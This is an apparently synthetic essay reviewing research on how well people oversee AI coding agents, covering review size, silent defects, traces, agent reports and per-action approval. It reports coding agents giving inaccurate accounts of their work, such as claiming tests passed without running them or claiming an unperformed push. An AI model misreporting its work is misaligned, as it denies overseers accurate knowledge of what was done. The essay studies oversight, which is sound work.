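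### Why larger changes are harder to review

The simplest reason is that reviewers spend less time on each line of a larger change. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, participants spent 16 seconds per line on the small change but only three to seven on the large ones. Participants who spent longer on their reviews found more defects, and review time predicted the number of defects found better than any other factor the researchers measured. Reviewing change A, one of the large ones, at the speed used for the small change would have taken over two hours.

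It isn't clear whether reviewers skim large changes because they are overwhelmed or because they decide careful reading isn't worth the effort. If large changes overloaded people's memory, performance should have dropped most for those who did worst on a memory test, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. The reason matters because a team can deal with low effort by setting aside more time, but that may not help someone who can't keep track of how the parts fit together.

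Memory seems to matter for defects that involve several parts of the code. In the small change, one file moved a column "from" one position "to" another, while a second file supplied the two positions in the opposite order. Each file looked reasonable alone, so a reviewer had to remember one while reading the other to notice the defect. People with better memory scores found somewhat more of these defects (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect), but they were no better at finding defects that were visible in one place. In a larger change, the two parts can be many files apart, or in different pull requests if someone splits the change badly.

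Unrelated edits add another difficulty, because the reviewer has to work out which lines belong together. In the Pac-Man experiment, one participant with the combined change complained that a method was used in only one place, when several other parts of the program also used it. False complaints like this waste the author's time and may make real warnings easier to dismiss. They can occur in small changes too, so a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug should be wary if it also tidies up the surrounding code.

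### How many defects escape

A hypothetical example shows how much the relation between change size and detection could matter. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines containing ten defects. If a reviewer reads everything as one change and catches 30% of the defects, the reviewer misses seven. If the same code arrives as five changes of 200 lines, each with two defects, and the reviewer catches 70%, the reviewer misses three of the ten on average.

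The advantage disappears if detection doesn't depend on size. A reviewer who catches half of the defects either way will miss five, however the developer divides the code. The table includes this case and two others:

| Assumption | Escape from one change of 1,000 lines | Escape from five changes of 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 30% in the large change and 70% in the small ones | 7 | 3 |
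| Reviewers catch 50% at either size | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewers catch 35% and 59%, as in the experiment by Baum and colleagues | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| As in the first row, but two of the ten defects lie between the small changes, where reviewers catch only 10% | 7 | 4.2 |

The rates in the third row come from changes of other sizes, so that row is only a rough guide. The last row includes defects that reviewers can't easily see in any one piece, such as mismatched time zones, and splitting still helps there. With the rates in the first row, splitting would stop helping only if nearly six of the ten defects were of this kind and reviewers missed all of them.

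The example leaves out the reviewer's time. At 300 lines an hour, reviewing 1,000 lines takes three hours and 20 minutes, whether they come as one change or five. A reviewer who spends one hour on the large change but 40 minutes on each of the five small ones may miss fewer mistakes in the small ones mostly because they get more than three times as much review time in total.

### Does this apply to code written by agents?

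Reading speed and memory are the reviewer's own limits, so they should apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Other aspects of review may change with agents, probably for the worse. Reviewers can take clumsy code as a sign that its author was confused or in a hurry. An agent's code usually reads smoothly even where it is wrong, which could make skimming more dangerous.

Reviewers also rely on authors to explain their work. In Fagan's inspections, the team found most errors while the programmer talked through the material. A developer who submits an agent's code may not understand it well enough to do this. SmartBear trusted authors' notes as evidence that authors had checked their code while writing the notes. An agent can write an explanation for every file, but that is no evidence that anyone has checked the code.

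Some evidence suggests that agents' code takes more work to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-generated code than about code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more problems or that reviewers found it harder to understand. We can't tell from them how many defects reviewers missed.

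No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the size of an agent's change and measured what reviewers missed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes close, since its participants judged an agent's code that sometimes contained planted defects, but every task was a single function. A direct test would give reviewers the same agent-written code either in one piece or in several, with the same defects and the same total time.

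Some developers already report larger changes. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, Brodzinski compared two similar projects at one software company, Lunar Logic. In the first, developers managed all the code themselves with some help from AI, and in the second, they had Claude write all of it. The median pull request grew from 66 to 210 lines and the average from 232 to 817, while the share of tiny ones fell from one in five to one in twenty. Brodzinski concludes from the SmartBear study that reviewers now catch fewer bugs, but didn't count any bugs. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, and Harvard researchers found that pull requests did not grow.

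The size of a change affects what reviewers catch only if somebody reviews it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, which leaves about 16% with a recorded review by a person. Some maintainers will have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by a person is probably higher.

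## Can people tell when an agent's finished work is wrong?

People often can't tell that an agent's work is wrong if it passes the available tests. In an experiment from October 2026, people working with a coding agent left 43 of 71 silent defects in place, even though each task was a single function and the instructions warned that the tests covered only the basics. Most of those who missed a defect were confident that their code was right. Those who fixed one had nearly always done a check that could expose it. A small task probably makes such a check easier to think of, but people can still fail to think of it.

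### Silent defects in single functions

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions of the kind gym software might need. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, silently defective on another and visibly failing on the third, in an order that varied by participant. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They also had automatic checks, which a function had to pass before they could hand it over.

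The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect cases with a recorded outcome:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Where others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required check alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 looked into a plausible but different risk |
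| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it |

Participants fixed two more defects in another way, at least one by reading the code and editing it directly. This brings the total to 28 out of 71, or 39%.

Most failures happened early. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. With revealing evidence, participants fixed the defect in 26 of 35 cases, and without it in only two of 36. The evidence doesn't deserve all the credit, because people who think of a good test are probably better programmers too. Some defects were also much easier to find than others:

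| Function | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | Two readings for one machine, out of order | 4 of 12 |
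| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separates them again while sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Two lines of data are enough to reveal any of these defects. Participants spent longer on the class times (8.7 minutes on average) than on the charges (6.1 minutes), but only one of the 12 who received faulty class times fixed them.

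People missed 61% of the silent defects even though the task was a single function, which is about as small as coding tasks get. The experiment didn't vary task size, so it doesn't show whether people would have missed even more in a larger task. It does show that even small tasks need a check that can reveal the mistake.

The paper doesn't report how often participants fixed the visible defects, and such a figure wouldn't mean much. A comment next to the failed checks pointed out the problem, and participants couldn't hand over the function until the checks passed. That rule was the main safeguard, and a project that refuses to merge code with failing tests has the same protection. This kind of rule doesn't catch silent defects, which by definition pass the checks.

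These results may not carry over exactly to professional work. Most participants rated their Python as intermediate, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to put much effort into. Developers who know the code and will have to maintain it might check more carefully. On the other hand, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

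### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected output for one input, under the conditions of the test. The code may still handle other inputs incorrectly, and the expected output can itself be wrong if whoever wrote the test misunderstood the requirement.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the booking service refuse any booking that overlaps an existing one in the same room. Two bookings overlap if each starts before the other ends:

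new start < existing end, and existing start < new end

The agent writes ≤ where it should have written <, which is the same slip as in the class times. If somebody has booked a room from 2 pm to 3 pm, the service will now refuse a booking from 3 pm to 4 pm, and nobody can hold meetings back to back. Here is what happens with different requests for that room:

| New booking | Correct rule | Faulty rule |
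|---|---|---|
| 9 am to 10 am | Accept | Accept |
| 1:30 pm to 2:30 pm | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2:15 pm to 2:45 pm | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 pm to 5 pm | Accept | Accept |
| 3 pm to 4 pm | Accept | **Refuse** |

The developer could try ten bookings like those in the first four rows and get ten correct answers. Picking times at random wouldn't help much. If the service takes bookings on the quarter hour between 8 am and 6 pm, the two rules give different answers for 36 of the 820 possible bookings, so ten random bookings would miss the error about 64% of the time. If people can book to the minute, the answers differ for only 540 of 180,300 bookings, and ten random ones would miss the error 97% of the time. One test is enough if the developer thinks to check what happens when one meeting ends just as another begins.

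The developer also has to know what the service should do. If cleaners need time between meetings, the service should refuse the 3 pm booking, and the "faulty" rule is closer to correct. A test can't show which behavior is right until somebody has decided whether to leave a gap between meetings.

A useful way to check a new test is to run it on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after a change is no evidence that the change achieved anything. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this automatically and requires the tests an agent writes for its change to fail on the original code.

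Many tests from agents can't show whether a fix worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that the tests supplied with merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases. Those tests may have helped show that the fix broke nothing, but they couldn't show that it made the software faster. The researchers measured the speed themselves for 30 merged fixes. Eighteen met their standard for an improvement, while nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower.

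A test can fail on the old code and still miss a defect in the new code. Before the change, the booking service had no rule about overlaps, so a test that checks whether it rejects the 1:30 pm booking would have failed. The test passes after the change, even though the agent wrote the wrong symbol.

Correct work can also fail a test. OpenAI says that tests from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, without other valid solutions in mind. For example, a test might require the exact words "End time must be after start time" and fail a correct change that phrases the message differently. Still, a failed test gives someone a reason to inspect the work, unlike a defect that produces no visible error.

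### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident than those who missed it, averaging 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

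Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend more time or run the code more often than people who rated themselves lower.

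Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have led participants to fix the defects they missed. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think.

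More skilled programmers seem to fix more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, practice at delegating won't replace the ability to judge the code, and agents let people produce code that they don't have the skill to check.

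People show the same overconfidence when they judge something even smaller than a function. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied assertions, which are statements that must be true when a program runs, or it stops with an error. For the booking service, an assertion might state that no two accepted bookings for a room overlap. Some researchers have suggested that developers could review a few AI-written assertions instead of the full code, which would give them much less to read.

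That works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions about the results of short functions were correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed for some lists that contained the same number twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. As with the gym functions, a short example would have exposed the problem, in this case one with a repeated number.

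Kaufman and colleagues also showed participants some assertions with a comment in plain English, but participants did no better on these than on assertions without one. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but participants were also more confident with the incomplete comment. This is a problem for developers who rely on an agent's summary of its work, because a summary that omits an important condition can still make the code seem clearer.

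GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions in this experiment. Newer models should write fewer bad assertions, but there is little reason to think people have become better at spotting them. Experience didn't predict accuracy here, but it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, possibly because the gym tasks in that study let participants run the code, and experienced programmers may be better at choosing what to run.

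### Why people stop checking

People have less reason to check an agent's work when the agent is good. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining an AI system's work closely at first, then letting it work on its own after it had done well. Another watched YouTube while Codex worked. Several didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went obviously wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

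Psychologists noticed similar habits long before coding agents existed. Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable, as when a developer hardly glances at the tenth pull request because the first nine were fine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described its effects on performance in a 1993 study of automation. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, as when a developer reads the code and has a doubt, but dismisses the doubt because the agent reported success. Skitka and colleagues studied it in aviation in 2000.

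Complacency can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes errors in ten of every 100 tasks and a developer catches 60% of them, so four get through. A new version makes errors in only five, but the developer has relaxed and catches 20% of them, so four still get through. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly developers' checking declines as agents improve. Checking less can still be sensible when an agent rarely makes mistakes and a mistake would do little harm.

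A visible failure might make people more careful, at least for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visibly failing task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the effect fades quickly, but they treat this as preliminary because those 11 cases came from six people.

Another reason for caution is that participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of the silent defects. If the warning had simply worn off, the other group should have returned to about that rate instead of dropping to 9%. The 9% figure is probably partly due to chance, or to the particular people and tasks in that group.

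The gain between rounds is more convincing. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three functions turned out. They didn't do extra checks any more often, since they already did some in over 90% of cases. But their checks were more often relevant to the task (63% of cases, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Practice may explain part of this gain, as may suspicion that the tasks contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

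Developers rarely get such quick feedback. A silent defect may go unnoticed for months, and the person who approved the change may never hear about it. Teams could recreate some of the effect by telling reviewers about bugs later found in code they had approved.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

In several other studies, experts reviewed agents' work that had passed its tests and decided whether it was good enough to merge.

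The first results are now mostly of historical interest. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read 15 of the pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

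Only four of those 15 passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready to merge, about a third of the time the task originally took. Four cases are too few for reliable percentages, and both projects have unusually high standards.

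METR (2026) then ran a larger comparison with four people who maintain well-known Python projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents built on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were small changes, since the original human solutions averaged about 17 lines. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and it didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

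The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' work that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when METR counted passing the tests as success, and about eight minutes when it counted the maintainers' approval. Both estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length.

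A rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong. The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get to respond to comments. So METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce work that maintainers would accept. We also can't tell from the study how many defects the maintainers missed, because nobody had planted any or made a complete list.

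Newer models do better, but code that passes tests still may not be fit to merge. For Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote detailed criteria for work in their own projects. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others receive a score for overall quality. The best model in the October results, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 45.5%. The share of its work that was fit to merge must be at least that high, because even acceptable solutions can lose points. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, though its own model scored well below the leaders.

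Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. The new tasks are larger, with solutions that change 89% more lines on average, but they also have stricter criteria and come from a wider range of projects, so the lower score can't be attributed to size.

Some of the new criteria cover requirements that the task description doesn't state. For instance, the description may point to a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. The agent made this mistake in the booking service when it checked the times of new bookings but not of edited ones. A reviewer who compares the diff only with the request will find that they match.

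Maintainers miss errors in human-written code too. Cognition examined the solutions that the projects had originally merged and often found subtle errors in unusual cases, including one security flaw. Its reference solution now differs from the original in 80% of the tasks.

Fixes made after a merge give another indication of how much reviewers miss. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. When merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest difference was that they had taken more commits.

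This seems to conflict with Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' finding that agents' changes to popular Python projects introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or less often. The two studies covered different projects and defined a bug differently, so it remains unclear whether agents introduce more bugs than people do. Both studies could count only the problems that somebody eventually noticed.

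## Does watching or approving the agent's steps help?

Watching an agent's steps helps people understand what it did, but it doesn't reliably help them notice a wrong result. In one small experiment, a better display of the steps made people more confident, yet they accepted just as many wrong answers. Approving steps one by one looks even less useful, because people in a much larger test approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Experienced users are more likely both to let the agent run and to interrupt it. That may be a better use of their attention, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors they catch this way.

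### What a trace contains

For the rule about impossible booking times, the trace would show each search, edit and test run, including any failed attempts. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 kinds of action that the coding agent OpenCode can take, including reading, writing, running commands, asking the user a question, requesting permission, and handing part of the job to another agent.

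Traces get long even on small tasks. Yan and colleagues ran OpenCode on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. The agent averaged 38 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) per task and finished in about four and a half minutes. A developer who spent ten seconds on each call would need over six minutes to read the trace, longer than the agent took to do the work. A job with a hundred times as many calls would take more than ten hours to read.

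A hard-to-find bug can produce a long trace even if the fix is tiny. When an agent spends days on a rewrite, the developer has to rely on a display that picks out the important parts, or on the agent's own summary.

### Looking for errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces help people find errors. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, used a web browser to run errands and answer questions rather than write software, so the results may not carry over fully to coding agents.

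In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could follow a trace containing the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

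The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

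Nine of the 12 participants found the material too long, too repetitive or hard to relate to anything meaningful. Eight wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later, which is when a long trace is hardest to read.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants looked at a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

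| Display | What it contained | Sound judgements when the agent was wrong | Sound judgements when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as a diagram | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

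The checklist did best, but participants also spent longest on it. Each display had its own questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which covered decisions the agent had made without asking.

The flowchart did worst, probably because a sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. This could easily happen with code. In the earlier example of overlapping bookings, the agent wrote ≤ where it should have written <. Its trace would look almost the same if it had written <, because it would still find the right file, add a rule, run the tests and get a pass.

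In the third study, the researchers put the checklist, the assumptions and the full trace into one interface, with links between them. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original kind of trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
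| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't say how many wrong answers participants accepted, but its averages imply 11 with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the original trace. So the new interface saved some time, but it didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

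One possible reason is that the green ticks beside requirements marked as complete were reassuring even when the agent had made a mistake. The researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't.

With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would have made the two interfaces look more alike than in everyday use.

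It is also hard to tell from a trace what the agent didn't do. Every participant in the third study thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, but they had no easy way to check whether it had missed a better source. In the earlier example where the agent forgot about edited bookings, every step in the trace would look fine, because the error is that the agent never opened the code for the edit page.

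### Better displays for coding traces

Yan and colleagues had more encouraging results with VibeTrace, a tool they built for OpenCode. It draws the trace as a branching diagram with failed actions in red, and users can click any step for details. The researchers took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question for each about what the agent had done, where it went wrong, or why. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary text log.

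| | Text log | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences are large and statistically significant. They don't contradict the Magentic-UI studies, because participants in this experiment answered specific questions, such as "why did this command fail?" They knew what to look for, and the answer was somewhere in the trace. Deciding whether a result is right is a different task, because people don't know what to look for and the trace may not contain the answer. The participants also didn't supervise an agent as it worked, and the tool's designers wrote the questions.

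A VibeTrace user asked an agent to compare two design techniques and present the findings as a web page, but the page never appeared. The diagram showed three failures in red. The user could ignore the first, a web search that had hit a usage limit, because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent lacked permission to write files. The trace helped explain a visible defect, but a silent one would not have been marked in red.

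Participants rarely read a trace from beginning to end. They usually started from the conversation with the agent and opened the trace to answer a specific question. Other developers seem to be selective too. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and how much time they had.

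Traces may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### The agent's own report

When an agent finishes, it writes a report of what it did, and many developers read this instead of the log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs, using a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

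A developer doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened, and a report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so leaving out 90% of the actions isn't as bad as it sounds. How often reports leave out something the developer needed to know matters more, but the study doesn't measure it. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a less complete report is a weak sign of a problem.

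It is also unclear how often reports are false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no action in the log to support 63 of them. They drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the result isn't an overall error rate. They had also used an AI model to judge these claims, but it agreed with the hand check only 56% of the time, and most of its errors favored the agent.

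One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for certain words and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the trace contained no push. Checking claims like these is probably the best everyday use of a trace. A developer can do it in seconds by looking for one command, whether the trace has 50 entries or 5,000.

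The study also found that, on average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had planned, so it is risky to read the plan and assume that the code follows it, as some developers did in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The true figure may be lower, because an AI model picked out the planned steps, and about a fifth of those in a sample the researchers checked weren't in the agent's text. Dropping a step can also be the right decision, and developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had departed from its plan.

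When an agent hadn't followed its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more closely. For example, if an agent planned to run tests but never did, its report might mention them anyway. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so they can't say that these reports were untrue. Still, the finding suggests that developers should check the log when they know the work didn't go as planned.

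Pull-request descriptions have much the same problem, because the agent often writes them too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents could produce misleading explanations at scale, and that very few researchers had checked whether agents' descriptions matched their code.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of the AIDev pull requests and found that Codex was the only one of five agents to use headings and lists often. Codex's pull requests also had the highest merge rate and the quickest decisions, but its changes were smaller too, so the formatting may not be the reason. The researchers didn't check whether any description was accurate.

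Developers took about a minute or less to decide on half of the Codex pull requests they merged or closed, which is too little time to review much code. Some may have checked the work before they opened the pull request, but others had probably read little beyond the agent's own account.

### Approving every action

A person can also supervise an agent by approving each action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command by default, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

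Users accept nearly all of these approval requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have either tried that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands.

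A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and two are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, and someone who never reads anything would approve 100%. Because these rates are almost identical, a better way to test how carefully people read is to plant a dangerous request and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

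This is a problem for using approvals on large tasks. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions, so an agent that asked for approval of every action would pass 50 requests in a typical session. On a job with thousands of actions, nearly all the requests would come after the point where testers mostly stopped refusing.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers at work may well refuse more requests. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between people, because those who click through requests quickly will reach 50 requests sooner.

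Anthropic also has a product to promote. It published the test to support its auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that repeatedly asking people to click "OK" won't make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

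Human approval would have added very little to the automatic check. The testers had refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but with all the interruptions that human approval brings.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

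### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

Instead of approving each step, users can let the agent work and step in when necessary. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users do this more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.

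Anthropic interprets this as better-targeted supervision. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. If they let the agent run, they have to watch for signs of trouble, and experience may teach them which signs matter. Users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less often.

The figures also fit the fatigue explanation, since people tired of clicking "approve" would turn on automatic approval whether or not they planned to supervise in some other way. A rise from 5% to 9% means experienced users still leave 91% of turns alone. That may be reasonable when most turns last under a minute and go well, but it isn't evidence of close attention.

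Users' reasons for interrupting partly support each side. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rest had nothing to do with errors, such as the 7% in which users already had enough help to continue alone. A good share of interruptions therefore redirect the work, but people mostly react to problems they can see, so they have no reason to step in when an agent introduces a defect and shows no sign of trouble.

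Other explanations have nothing to do with supervision. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, and some users may have been slow to find the setting that changes this. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

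Both interpretations could be true of the same person, who might ignore routine requests but still notice when an agent heads in the wrong direction. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the errors they prevented, so its figures don't measure how well this kind of oversight works. Researchers could test it directly by planting an error in a long run and checking whether experienced users stop the agent more often than new users do.

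People seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Across Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure between two options, but not when it has misread the request and doesn't realize it should ask.

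In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise an agent on live websites and compared four ways of doing so. The choice of strategy had a clearer effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer such actions under plan-based strategies. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

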